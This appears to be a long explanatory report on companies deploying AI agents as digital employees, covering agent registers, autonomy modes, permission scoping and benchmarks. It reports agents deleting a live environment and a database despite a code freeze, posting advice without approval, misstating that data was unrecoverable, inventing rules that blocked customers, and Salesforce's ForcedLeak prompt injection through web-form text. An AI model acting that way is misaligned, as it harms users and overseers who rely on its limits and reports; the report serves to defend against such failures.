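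Cursor kept using AI for support. In December 2025, Truell said an internal AI help desk was handling 80% of the company's employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). An internal help desk seems a safer use for an agent that sometimes invents rules, because employees can ask a colleague when an answer looks odd.

### Who answers, and what the companies changed

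A tribunal held Air Canada responsible for what its AI agent told customers, while Cursor chose to accept responsibility for its agent's statements. Because a tribunal decided only one of these cases, they don't settle the law, but they suggest that a company gains little by blaming the software.

Klarna and Salesforce changed what their agents were allowed to do after problems appeared, and not always in the same direction. Salesforce first gave its agent a list of competitors not to discuss. The list included Microsoft, so the agent refused to help customers connect Microsoft Teams to Salesforce. The company replaced the list with an instruction to "act in Salesforce's best interest". This fixed the Teams problem, but the rule is vague, and an agent that follows it may not serve a customer who wants to cancel. By mid-2026 Salesforce was relying more on fixed program logic because its agents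 still made things up.

A company can rewrite an AI agent's instructions in minutes, but rebuilding a support team takes much longer. Klarna had to recruit again, and Salesforce's former support engineers now have other jobs. A company should test its resolution rate against repeat contacts for a few months before it lets people go.

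## Registering and supervising AI employees: Workday, Microsoft and the products of 2026

A company can probably remember who set up a single AI agent and what it may do, but with fifty agents it needs a list. Lattice, which makes human resources (HR) software, announced such a list in July 2024 and abandoned it three days later.

### Lattice's employee records

In *Today, Lattice Makes History and Leads the Way in Responsible Employment* (Franklin, 2024), Lattice's chief executive announced on 9 July that "digital workers" would have official employee records. Each would be given goals, performance measures, access to suitable systems and a manager, "just as any person would be". A screenshot showed a sales agent called Piper on a company's organisation chart, and Franklin named Devin among the AI products that were becoming "our colleagues".

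People objected quickly. Sawyer Middeleer, who worked at an AI sales company, wrote on LinkedIn that treating agents as employees "disrespects the humanity of your real employees", as Rogelberg reported in *A $3 billion software unicorn scrapped its plan to give AI ‘workers’* (2024). 404 Media described confusion about what the plan would mean for human staff. On 12 July Lattice announced it would not pursue digital workers any further.

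A month later Franklin said that critics had misunderstood her. HR Brew's *Lattice CEO explains ‘big misunderstanding’ over AI rollout* (2024) quotes her as saying that the company wanted "a human directly in charge and accountable for that AI". Agents would have had a separate type of record and a different colour on the chart. Her aim was reasonable, but Lattice largely caused the misunderstanding, because its announcement had promised to treat agents like any other employee. The critics mostly disliked the comparison with people, but companies still needed to know which agents they had, what those agents could access and who was responsible for them.

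### Workday's register

Workday, a larger HR software company, announced a list of this kind in February 2025, according to the consultancy Redress Compliance. The list, called the Agent System of Record, covers agents built by Workday, its partners or the customer. According to Workday (2026), each entry gives the agent's name, a description, its skills (the tasks it can do) and the tools that each skill may use.

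When an admin configures an agent, Workday creates an account for it but keeps the account switched off until the admin activates the agent. Each skill then runs in one of two modes.

In delegate mode, the agent acts for the person who asked. The software first checks whether that person may use the skill, then whether she may see the data or take the action herself. Suppose a company lets only recruiters use a skill that creates job openings. An employee outside that group can't use the skill, even if she has the right to create openings by hand. A recruiter can use it, but only if her own permissions also cover the action. If *U* is the set of actions the user may take and *S* is the set that the skill's tools can take, the agent can take only those in both sets:

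*U* ∩ *S*.

In ambient mode, a schedule or an event starts the agent, and it works with permissions an admin has granted to its own account. Workday keeps no list of permitted users for these skills because nobody talks to the agent directly. People can still influence the agent through the event that starts it. For example, a clerk who isn't allowed to pay suppliers might be able to upload an invoice that causes the agent to pay one.

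For delegated work, Workday's log records the agent under "By User" and the person under "On Behalf Of User". For ambient work, it records only the agent. The log doesn't record why either of them acted. Workday reports inputs and outputs only for agents it built, and that data goes back 30 days. If another vendor's agent changes a salary record, the customer has to ask that vendor what the agent had been reading.

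An admin can deactivate an agent, which hides it from users but keeps its entry so that someone can reactivate it later, according to a September 2026 edition of Workday's guide. A thief who has copied one of the agent's access tokens (temporary passes to the system) could reuse it until it expires. Workday says it can't detect this for customers, who must disable the agent's login client themselves. The July edition lists the lifetime of an outside agent's token as one hour in one place and four hours in another, so an admin should check which applies.

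The entry identifies who built the agent, but Workday's list of what the entry contains doesn't include an employee responsible for the agent. Having a responsible employee was the part of Lattice's plan that Franklin defended most strongly.

### Microsoft's sponsors

Many companies manage their staff accounts and logins in Microsoft's Entra system, and by June 2026 they could do the same for agents with Entra Agent ID. Creating an agent identity there requires a sponsor, a person or group accountable for the agent's purpose and for deciding whether the company still needs it. According to Microsoft, an agent can also have an owner, who handles its technical settings, and a manager, who can request access for it but can't change or delete it.

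The requirement guarantees that each agent has a named sponsor, but not that the sponsor monitors it. If an employee creates an agent through an application and names no sponsor, the software normally makes that employee the sponsor. If the sponsor leaves, the role passes to the sponsor's manager, who may never have heard of the agent. A group can also be the sponsor, in which case every member may assume that another member is monitoring the agent.

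Agents can receive rights in "access packages", bundles of permissions that can have an end date. The agent, its sponsor or an admin can request a package, and approvers named in advance decide whether to grant it. The sponsor gets a reminder as the end date approaches. If the sponsor doesn't respond, the agent loses the access, according to Microsoft. This default is safer than that of Devin's schedules, which keep running if everyone forgets about them.

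An agent can also get permissions without a request, by inheriting them from the blueprint it was made from, a template shared by agents of the same kind. One setting automatically gives all these agents any permission an admin later adds to the blueprint. Microsoft recommends listing the inherited permissions one by one instead.

If five sales teams each have an agent made from the same blueprint, an admin can disable all five at once in an emergency. Admins can also disable a single agent or block every agent in the company, though Microsoft warns that a complete block may push teams towards accounts that are harder to recognise as agents. According to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*, an independent tracker of changes to Microsoft's documentation, sponsors can disable an agent, but only an owner or an admin can switch it back on.

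The tracker's November 2026 edition also describes an inactivity policy that Microsoft was still testing. The policy notifies an agent's owners after 60 days without activity, disables the agent after 90 and deletes it after 455. It should catch abandoned agents, but it would miss the Monday clean-up job, which counts as active because it still runs every week, even though it finds nothing to do.

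### An agent's own account or a person's

An agent can work under a person's login, act for a person under its own recorded identity, or use an account of its own. The choice affects both its reach and the evidence it leaves:

| Arrangement | What the agent can reach | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| It signs in as a person | Everything that person can reach | The person |
| It acts for a person in Workday's delegate mode | What both the person and the skill allow | The agent and the person |
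| It uses its own account | What an admin has granted to that account | The agent |

The first arrangement is the worst for an investigator, who can't tell the employee's actions from the agent's. The second suits questions whose answer depends on who is asking, such as "How much holiday do I have left?" The third is usually the best fit for a standing role, where the agent often works without a request from anyone. Devin's run-as setting offers buyers a similar choice. But an agent's own account has less access than a person's only if somebody keeps its permissions limited, and excessive access has already contributed to several incidents.

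Microsoft also lets an agent have a second account that works like an employee's, which it suggests for "long-term digital employees" that need mailboxes, chat access and a place in HR systems. An ordinary agent identity can't appear on the organisation chart, but an agent with one of these user accounts can, so Microsoft now offers a place on the chart like Piper's as a feature. The account has no password, so nobody can sign in with it as they would with a colleague's account, and it can't hold privileged administrator roles.

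Microsoft's audit logs don't separate AI agents from other accounts by default, and they record anything an agent does through its user account as a user's work. According to Microsoft's FAQ, an investigator has to look up the account's number to find out that it belongs to an agent. The sign-in logs, however, do have a filter for agents.

Access rules can miss agents for a similar reason. Entra's Conditional Access policies control which accounts may sign in to what. A policy aimed at agent identities doesn't apply when an agent acts on behalf of an employee, because the software treats the request as the employee's. An admin who blocks every agent identity may therefore still have agents working through employees' access. A policy aimed at all users also doesn't apply to agents' user accounts, according to *Microsoft Entra Agent ID*.

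Microsoft's pages also give conflicting accounts of what happens when an admin deletes an agent. According to the common questions, the agent's user account stays in the directory, unable to sign in, until somebody removes it, but according to a developer page, the account is removed automatically. It would be sensible to check whether the account is still there after deleting an agent.

### How four vendors describe autonomy

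A register records what an agent may do, but the company also has to decide which of those things the agent may do without asking. Four products launched for business customers in 2026 show how vendors present this choice. Workday and Microsoft publish detailed manuals, but the evidence for these four products consists of press releases and trade press reports based on the vendors' own statements, so it shows what the vendors promise and not how the software behaves.

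According to its press release, the only source for this account, Cyndra AI (2026) offers Supervised, Semi-autonomous and Autonomous modes. In Supervised mode, sensitive actions such as sending an email or updating a customer record wait until a person approves them with one click. The release doesn't define the other two modes. Cyndra also says that its servers hold the passwords and keys, so the agent never sees them and the customer can withdraw any of them. That would be an enforced limit in all three modes. Agencies can resell Cyndra's agents under their own brand, and their clients should ask who can change the mode.

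Payouts.com, a payments company, sells agents for finance departments under the name Digital Employee. The Paypers, a trade publication, reports, citing the company, that new customers start with two weeks of "shadow mode" and that the agents send weekly reports once they work alone. Payouts.com also describes spending limits and a policy engine that can require several people to approve a large transfer. Customers who build their own agents can write policies in plain language. A buyer should ask which of these rules the software enforces.

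Atomicwork's "AI Coworkers" handle internal requests, such as an employee's request for access to an application. In its June press release, Atomicwork (2026) says that each has a job role, a budget, limited permissions and an audit trail, and that they can delegate work to one another. In November the company added a marketplace of coworkers that it certifies itself. Dotson reports in *Atomicwork launches certified AI coworker marketplace for enterprise IT and security* (2026) that the certificate confirms a coworker has the connections and skills its role needs. Based on that description, the certificate doesn't include an error rate.

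Dotson also cites Atomicwork's figures for access requests. The median request took about 18 seconds when it needed no approval and about 2.5 hours when it did, roughly 500 times as long. The applications that need approval are presumably riskier, so the two groups aren't alike, but such a large gap gives customers a reason to drop approvals.

CollectivIQ goes furthest in presenting its agents as people. Each of its "Digital Direct Reports" has a first and last name and keeps a continuing record of its duties, past work and users' preferences. In its press release, CollectivIQ (2026) says that actions "can require approvals when appropriate", which leaves open what is appropriate and who decides. Mitchell (2026), in *CollectivIQ launches AI workers for workplace roles*, notes that the company tested the product at Buyers Edge Platform, whose leadership team also founded CollectivIQ, so the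 early evidence comes from a closely connected company. The other customer named in the article, Mohegan, is still "exploring" what the agents can do.

Colleagues can't tell from an agent's full name what it is permitted to do, and the name could mislead them. An employee who gets an email from "Laura Bennett" asking for a supplier's bank details may reply as if a person had sent it.

### One invoice in three modes

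In shadow operation, as engineers normally use the term, an agent works on real cases while people do the job as before, and its decisions have no effect. In supervised operation, the agent prepares each action and a person approves it. In autonomous operation, it acts alone within its limits.

Suppose a company receives an invoice for $4,800 from a firm that supplies its cardboard boxes. The amount matches the purchase order and the boxes have arrived. But a fraudster has altered the invoice, so the bank account on it is not the one in the company's records. The company lets its agent pay up to $5,000 without approval. (The case is invented.)

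| Mode | What the agent does | What people do | If the agent overlooks the new bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow | Records that it would pay | Process the invoice themselves, then compare | No money moves on the agent's decision |
| Supervised | Prepares the payment and waits | Approve or reject it | The fraudster gets $4,800 if the approver overlooks it too |
| Autonomous | Pays | Read the weekly report | The fraudster gets $4,800, and the company may find out only when the supplier complains |

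The company needs software that pays only to the account in the supplier's record, and an agent with no right to edit that record. With both in place, the payment fails even when the agent operates autonomously. Because the amount is ordinary, neither the spending limit nor a rule that several people must approve large transfers helps in any mode.

Permissions can also enforce the mode. Auditoria, whose invoice-processing agent works with Workday, tells admins to grant the agent's account access to supplier and invoice data and, separately, the right to submit processed invoices to Workday. An admin who withheld the second right during a trial could be sure that the agent changed nothing in Workday, regardless of its settings.

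Shadow operation is the lowest-risk way to find mistakes, but the comparison is only useful if the clerk decides before seeing the agent's answer, because otherwise the clerk may simply agree with it. The trial also can't show how the agent handles the consequences of its actions. If it would have emailed the supplier to query the bank account, nobody learns how it would have handled the fraudster's reply.

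### What justifies moving up

Two weeks of shadow operation may not be enough. Payouts.com sells one of its agents for the month-end close, when a company settles its accounts for the month. Many two-week periods don't include a month-end, so the agent could finish its trial without having done a close.

The number of cases matters too. If an agent makes serious errors at a rate *e*, the chance that it processes *n* invoices without one is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. This chance is 5% when *e* is about 3/*n*, so a clean record on *n* invoices rules out only error rates above about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. A company that handles 300 invoices in a fortnight could therefore see no serious errors in that time, even if its agent makes them on 1% of invoices. At that rate, the agent would make 78 serious errors over a year of 7,800 invoices.

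Whether 1% is acceptable depends on the cost of checking. Let *c* be the cost of one approval, *L* the loss from one error and *d* the share of errors that an approver would catch. Approval saves money when *e* × *d* × *L* is greater than *c*, so the break-even error rate is

*e* = *c* / (*d* × *L*).

If an approval costs $4 of staff time, an error costs $2,000 and approvers catch 80% of errors (all invented figures), checking breaks even at an error rate of 0.25%. The company would need about 1,200 invoices without a serious error, or eight weeks' worth, before it had good grounds to stop checking. This assumes that next year's invoices will resemble this year's, but fraudsters have a strong incentive to change theirs.

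This calculation is also a reason not to set a single mode for the whole agent. An agent might be ready to handle repeat orders from a known supplier on its own after two months, but never be ready to make first payments to new suppliers that way. Cyndra describes its modes as settings for each AI employee, which seems coarse compared with Devin's separate settings for each tool.

If people approve 99% of an agent's payments during supervised operation, the agent may be very accurate, or the approvers may be approving them without checking. A company can tell the difference by including a few invoices with known faults and counting how many the approvers reject. It should also repeat some of the trial when the vendor changes the model, or if the agent keeps learning on the job. CollectivIQ claims that its agents become "increasingly effective over time" because they retain context, which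 would also mean that they behave somewhat differently months after the company tested them.

Someone who would have to answer for the loss should decide whether an agent can work with less supervision. For invoices, that is probably the financial controller, not the manager who promised to save money or the vendor who wants a success story. Naming a sponsor isn't enough, since at Microsoft the sponsor may simply be whoever created the agent. Microsoft's rule for switching agents off is a better model because it makes stopping easier than restarting. A company could let anyone in the finance team return the agent to supervised operation at once, but require the controller's approval to loosen supervision again.

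## Four access failures: Amazon, Meta, Replit and Salesforce

Between July 2025 and March 2026, AI agents deleted a customer's database on Replit, took a live Amazon service offline and gave bad advice that exposed data at Meta. Researchers also found a way to make Salesforce's Agentforce leak customer records. Of these agents, only Agentforce is sold to do an employee's job. Amazon's Kiro and Replit's Agent are coding tools, and Meta built its agent for its own staff. The other three failures still matter to buyers of digital employees because permissions work the same way whatever the vendor calls the product.

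### Amazon: an agent with an engineer's permissions

In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, let the AI coding tool Kiro make changes to a live system. Kiro decided to "delete and recreate the environment" the service ran on, and the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the Financial Times got this account from four people familiar with the matter. The outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they are spending, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China.

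The newspaper reported that AWS treated Kiro as an extension of the engineer using it and gave it the same permissions. AWS would normally require a second person to approve the change, but the engineers didn't need that approval. A narrower role or a second approval could have prevented the deletion.

In its public reply, Amazon blamed "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and said no customers had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told the trade news site The Stack that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts. Amazon hasn't explained why that default didn't prevent the outage. Either someone had turned off the authorisation requests or someone approved the deletion. A senior employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent work "without intervention",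 which suggests the requests were off.

Amazon also argues that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. A person with the same role could have deleted the environment too, but an experienced engineer would be unlikely to fix a fault by deleting a live system. Companies often leave experienced engineers with more access than they need and rely on their judgement, which is much riskier when an agent has the same permissions.

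After the outage, AWS trained staff and began requiring peer review for access to live systems. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers an agent's access.

The Financial Times also reported a second outage, involving another coding tool, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon calls the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". In March 2026, internal Amazon documents described a "trend of incidents" and at first listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor, according to Fortune (2026). CNBC reported that the reference to AI disappeared before staff met to discuss the incidents. Amazon says that only one of them involved AI, and that AI didn't cause it.

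### Meta: advice posted without approval

In March 2026 a Meta engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a technical question a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The answer was meant only for the engineer, but the agent posted it on the forum without asking. An employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours other employees could see company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta classed the incident as a SEV1, its second-highest severity level, according to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026).

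The Information, which first reported the story from internal messages and an incident report, described the agent as similar to OpenClaw. The agent could evidently both read the forum and post there. If the software had held the agent's posts for approval, the engineer could have checked the answer first, but might still have missed the mistake.

Meta's spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, told The Verge that the agent only answered a question. The reply had a footer identifying it as a bot's, and Clayton said that an engineer who knew better or made other checks would have avoided the incident. Meta says that no user data was mishandled, and it told Axios (*Welcome to the AI agent arms race*) that it has no evidence that any employee looked at the exposed data.

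Clayton's description of the agent's part seems fair, but it shows the limits of checking only what an agent can do directly. The damage came when an employee used much wider permissions than the agent's to follow its advice, which it gave through a permission that looks harmless, posting on a staff forum. Meta therefore also needed a check on changes that widen access to sensitive data, whoever suggests them. Privacy Guides' *Severe Meta Cybersecurity Incident Caused by AI Agent* (2026) mentions that, according to an employee, other security problems made the incident more severe.

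### Replit: a code freeze that was only an instruction

Replit lets people build apps by describing them to a coding agent. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs the software business community SaaStr, had been building an app this way for nine days. He had ordered a code freeze, meaning nobody, including the agent, should change anything. The agent deleted the app's live database anyway, along with records of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies.

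SaaStr says it had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, which Intercom recommends for Fin's most important instructions. When some database queries came back empty, the agent ran commands that destroyed the data. It then said the data couldn't be recovered, but Lemkin restored it. He suspected that the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options, according to Fortune (2025).

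The app stored test and live data in the same database. The agent needed to change test records to do its ordinary work, and no permission could have let it do that without also letting it change live records. SaaStr admits it had never considered that test and live data might share a database.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied two days after Lemkin's first post about the deletion. He called it "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible, and he offered a refund, as SFist (2025) reported. Replit then made several changes:

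- It began giving apps separate development and production databases. The production database is the one with live data.
- It improved its rollback system, which returns an app to an earlier state. Checkpoints now save the contents of connected databases as well as the code, according to Replit's *Checkpoints and Rollbacks*.
- It gave the agent access to Replit's own documentation, so that it could describe the recovery options correctly.
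- It announced a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss an app with the agent without risking changes to it.

The separate database is the most important change because it replaces an instruction with an enforced limit. Replit says in its current documentation that the agent can't modify the production database and can only read a copy of it. Changes to the database's structure, such as deleting a column, still pass from development to production when the user publishes the app. The software flags changes that could remove data and waits for the user's approval, but a user who approves them without reading can still lose live records.

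This protection applies to the production database that Replit manages. Some apps instead use an outside database and store its login among their secrets. The agent can presumably change that database if the login allows it, so the customer should give the agent a login with restricted rights.

SaaStr was less satisfied with the planning-only mode, which it said wouldn't truly enforce a code freeze. The mode protects the app only while the user stays in it. If the user returns to normal building and types "change nothing", the agent could still make changes despite the instruction.

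### Salesforce: outside text in customer records

In September 2025 Noma Security disclosed ForcedLeak, a flaw in Agentforce with a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. This was a demonstration by researchers, not a theft.

Salesforce's Agentforce agent was supposed to answer employees' questions about potential customers. It could read those customers' CRM records, including text that strangers had entered in a public web form, and its output could reach certain outside web addresses. The security firm Noma showed that an outsider could hide instructions in a form entry. When an employee later asked the agent about that entry, it followed the hidden instructions as well as the employee's request. This put contact details, sales plans and internal messages at risk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed*.

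Salesforce already had a list of trusted addresses, but the registration for one had expired, so an attacker could have bought it. The company secured that address again and released patches that stop Agentforce agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. The Hacker News (2025) quotes Salesforce calling the list a "defense-in-depth control", which is meant to keep data from leaving even after a prompt injection succeeds.

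That is a sensible place for the limit, since the model may well be fooled again. Noma's Alon Tron told Dataconomy that the patches work but that it is still hard to get an AI to recognise malicious text. The list also needs maintenance, because a safe address can change owners after an admin approves it, and the software will still accept it.

Blocking the route by which data leaves doesn't remove hostile text already in the records. The text can stay there until an agent retrieves it to answer an ordinary question, so security specialists advised customers to search their existing records for suspicious entries.

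### Permissions for one task at a time

Each of the four agents could do something that its immediate task didn't require. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposes to prevent this by choosing an agent's permissions anew for each task, in three steps:

1. Software looks up the agent's role and finds the most that it may ever hold. In Noyan's fictional company, for example, an engineering agent may read databases but a legal agent may not.
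2. A classifier, which is a language model separate from the agent, reads the request and predicts which permissions it needs. A risky permission, such as emailing outsiders, requires a more confident prediction than reading the company's internal wiki.
3. Software removes dangerous combinations. An agent that can read the database can't also email outsiders or contact websites, because a prompt injection could then make it send the data out.

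The agent gets only the permissions that its role allows and the classifier also predicts, minus any that the third step removes. An engineering agent that has to summarise a wiki page would get permission only to read the wiki, even though its role allows twelve other tools.

Noyan's July 2026 study provides 600 invented tasks for training and testing the classifier, but Noyan hasn't built the whole system. A language model wrote requests that employees in six departments might make, without seeing the list of 15 permissions, which includes reading code, running code and writing to Slack. In a separate step, a model chose the fewest permissions each request needed.

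To check these choices, a reviewer labelled 60 of the tasks without seeing the model's answers, which produced 688 yes-or-no decisions to compare. Most tasks need only two to four permissions, so two people who mostly answered "no" would agree often by chance. Noyan therefore uses Cohen's kappa,

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance.

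| Measure | Before resolving disagreements | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | 0.917 | 0.967 |
| Tasks with exactly the right permissions | 68.3% | 85.0% |
| Rate of missing permissions | 8.1% | 4.4% |
| Rate of unnecessary permissions | 1.3% | 0.2% |

The second column is more favourable partly because the same reviewer went back over the disagreements and decided that half were human mistakes. Noyan acknowledges the risk of bias and published the full list so others can check it. Even after this review, 9 of the 60 tasks had at least one wrong permission. These figures describe the labels in the data set. Nobody has yet trained the classifier, which could make more mistakes than there are in the labels it learns from.

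Noyan also reports that cases in which a task needed a permission outside its department's limit fell from 46 to 3. The number fell mainly because the limits were widened, so the drop doesn't show that the agents became safer. For instance, three more departments got permission to read email. Noyan argues that the original limits had overlooked normal work, which is plausible, and a company could use invented tasks to find such gaps before it deploys an agent.

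The study doesn't test the scheme on real incidents, but it is possible to work out roughly what it would have done in these four:

| Incident | Likely effect of per-task permissions |
|---|---|
| Amazon | Prevents the deletion if deleting an environment requires a different permission from changing one |
| Meta | Prevents the post, since analysing a question doesn't require writing to the forum |
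| Replit | Helps only if the classifier takes the code freeze into account, because normal building required access to the shared database |
| Salesforce | Prevents the leak if the software recognises every route by which data can leave |

The Salesforce case also shows a weakness in the third step. Noyan's rules remove listed tools, such as external email, but data can sometimes leave through the agent's ordinary output.

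### When nobody knows the tasks in advance

Noyan's scheme is for agents that work on behalf of employees, and the study excludes fully autonomous agents from its threat model. One reason is that an autonomous agent may not belong to a department whose limits it can use. Noyan suggests giving such an agent its own account and limit, much as AWS does for software.

A standing role can fit the scheme. The owner of the bug channel doesn't know in advance what customers will report, but if each report starts a new session, the software can choose that session's permissions based on the report. This is harder with a long-running session like the parent in Devin's Auto-triage, which handles every message. Such a parent should have little access and leave the investigations to child sessions with narrower permissions.

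Some tasks also turn out to need more access than the first request suggests. In Noyan's example, an agent starts by reading a ticket, finds that it needs the code, and then has to run the code to reproduce the bug. The classifier's only input is the first request, so it either grants too little access and interrupts the work or grants too much from the start. The agent could ask a person for more access, as Devin does when its network policy blocks a site, but at night it might wait hours for a reply. For the bug channel, a reasonable compromise would be to let the agent read code and logs in every investigation but require approval before it changes anything.

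The classifier's mistakes would add to the waiting. If a channel received 40 reports a day and the classifier did as well as the study's labels, about six sessions a day would start with the wrong permissions, most of them with too few.

A more serious problem is that outsiders can write the task descriptions. When an employee asks for a summary, the classifier reads the employee's words. In the bug channel it would read the customer's report, and a hostile report could cause it to grant more access. Noyan answers that even then the classifier can't exceed the role's limit or allow a forbidden combination. A company should therefore set the role's limit as if the classifier didn't exist. If that limit includes everything the agent might need in a year, a successful attack could gain almost all of that access.

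Persistent memory creates another gap, because the forbidden combinations apply to one task at a time. Suppose that on Monday the agent can read the customer database but can't email outsiders, and it saves a customer's details in its notes. On Tuesday it can email outsiders but can't read the database. Neither session breaks the rule, yet on Tuesday the agent can send out what it saved on Monday. To prevent this, the software would have to treat notes from a restricted session as restricted data too.

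Noyan also describes an observe-only mode, which may be the most useful part of the scheme for a standing role today. The agent keeps all of its role's permissions, and the software records each use that the full system would have denied. This doesn't stop an attack, but after a month or two the owner of the bug channel would know which permissions the agent had never used and could remove them from the role.

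## How well AI agents do the jobs they are sold for

An agent can stay within its permissions and still do its job badly. Most published tests give an agent one clearly described task and check the result. An employee also has to decide which requests deserve attention, ask for missing information, and do acceptable work on the hundredth case as well as the first. An agent that scores well on these tests may therefore be a poor choice for an ongoing role.

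### Devin's early trial

The AI research company Answer.AI tried Devin on its own work for a month. *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* (January 2025) reports that Devin failed at 14 of 20 tasks and succeeded at 3, and the other 3 were inconclusive. Devin did well at copying data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. But one team member spent several hours trying to get it to add a check on users' input, then gave up and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes.

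The team found no pattern that predicted which tasks would succeed. This is a bigger problem for a standing role than the failure rate, because an owner who can't predict what the agent will get right can't set useful limits on its tasks. Devin also spent over a day on an impossible task. It tried to put several applications into one deployment on Railway, a hosting service that doesn't support this, and made up Railway features.

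The trial is too small and too old to show how good Devin is now. Several of the failures also involved Answer.AI's own tools, so another company might have had better results.

### Merged pull requests

Cognition's *Devin's 2025 Performance Review* (2025) reports that people merged 67% of Devin's pull requests, up from 34% a year earlier. Cognition merged 659 Devin pull requests into its own code in one week of February 2026, compared with 154 in its best week of 2025, but that count leaves out the ones it rejected.

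Independent figures cover only public projects. Amplifying's *Devin*, a page on a site that tracks AI coding tools, gives a merge rate of 70.4% for the 83,590 pull requests that Devin opened on public GitHub between 24 August and 18 October 2026. Amplifying had reported 60.3% for an eight-week period ending in mid-August. Devin may have improved, but its users also changed. The most recent 12,600 or so pull requests came from 1,756 people in the earlier count and 1,220 in the later one. Amplifying can't see companies' private repositories, where much of Devin's paid work presumably takes place.

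A merge shows that somebody accepted a change, but the change may still not work. Only 18.3% of the merged pull requests in Amplifying's sample had a review by a person other than the author. The share was 51.6% in repositories that belonged to a company or had at least ten stars (GitHub's bookmarks). In a smaller sample of 120, the median time to merge was 23 minutes. The person who asked for the change may have read it carefully without leaving a review, but the data can't show whether this happened.

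Cognition's *Estimating the Productivity of an Autonomous AI Software Engineer* (2026) acknowledges that counting merged pull requests misses defects that people find later. The count also leaves out work that doesn't produce a pull request, such as finding the cause of a fault. Cognition tested its estimates of time saved on 233 sessions, and 63 of them produced no pull request.

For the bug channel, the most serious gap is that the merge rate counts only work that Devin attempted. If Devin ignores a report of a serious fault, it opens no pull request and its merge rate doesn't change. The rate could also have risen without any improvement in Devin if users learned which tasks to give it. In its 2025 review, Cognition said Devin did best on tasks with clear requirements that would take a junior engineer four to eight hours, and usually did worse when people kept adding instructions after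 it had started. The owner of a bug channel can't choose tasks this way so easily, because customers often add details after the work has begun.

Newer models score much higher on some parts of a software engineer's job than on others. In October 2026, Scale Labs, which publishes tests of AI models, listed a top score of 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a test of long programming tasks in open-source projects. The top scores were 67% for writing tests, 63% for answering questions about a codebase and 59% for restructuring code without changing its behaviour. These scores are for models in general coding tools, not for Devin, but a software engineer has to do all four kinds of work.

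### Sales and service work in CRMArena-Pro

Researchers at Salesforce built a test of the office work that companies might give to Agentforce. *CRMArena-Pro* (Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues, 2025) describes 19 tasks, such as sending a support case to the right queue or finding an invalid combination of products in a price quote. The researchers filled two Salesforce systems with invented records, one for a company that sells to businesses and one for a company that sells to consumers. About two-thirds of the professionals who tried each system rated it realistic.

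In the single-turn version, the agent gets everything it needs in one message. In the multi-turn version, a second language model plays a user who reveals the details gradually, so the agent has to ask for them. The leading agents succeeded at about 58% of single-turn tasks and about 35% of multi-turn ones. They did best at following set workflows, where the top agents succeeded at more than 83% of single-turn tasks.

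Real customers rarely give all the details in their first message, so the 35% figure is more relevant to support work. It probably understates what agents can do now, because the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. But the test was easier than a real job in one respect, because the agents could search records and reply but couldn't change anything, so their mistakes never led to a wrong refund or a deleted order.

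The researchers also asked the agents for information they should have refused to reveal, such as another customer's phone number, internal sales figures and unpublished prices. The agents showed almost no awareness that it was confidential. Instructions about confidentiality helped, but often made the agents worse at their ordinary tasks. This is another reason to protect confidential data with enforced limits.

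### Freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests agents on 240 projects that people were paid to do. Most came from freelancers on Upwork, and they include animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers 28.9 hours on average, and the median price was $200. An agent gets the original brief and files, and three people compare its work with the freelancer's. The agent passes if most of them think a reasonable client would accept its work as at least equal to the freelancer's.

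The judges agreed with each other 94.4% of the time, but nearly all the work failed, and two judges who each rejected 97% of it at random would also agree about 94% of the time. The researchers did recheck every piece of work marked as successful, which helps guard against scores that are too high.

The best score has risen quickly:

| Date | Best agent | Projects passed | Out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
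| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.25% | 51 |

GPT-6 Astra came second in October with 20.83%, only one project fewer than the leader, so the test can't show which of the two is better.

Some of the early failures were basic. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes, and 17.6% of deliverables had corrupted files. But the original tests also put the agents at a disadvantage, with a one-hour time limit and little of the software that the projects required (Brand and Burnham, 2026, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*).

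By mid-2026 each agent had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications and a second agent to criticise its work, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The better set-up therefore explains part of the rise in scores. The choice of model also mattered, since under the new conditions Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and Fable 5 scored 15.8%.

An agent that passes a fifth of these projects may be worth less than a fifth of a freelancer, because somebody has to check all its work to find the fifth that passes, and checking can take expertise. For one project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom. The picture was supposed to show the agent's 3D model, but the agent had made it with an image generator. The model itself was misshapen and had no surface detail, and a client would have had to open it to find out.

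Clients also can't use the length of a project to predict whether an agent will complete it successfully. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates were no lower on projects that had taken people longer. A rule such as "give the agent anything under four hours" would therefore be a poor way to decide which tasks to assign to an agent in this kind of work.

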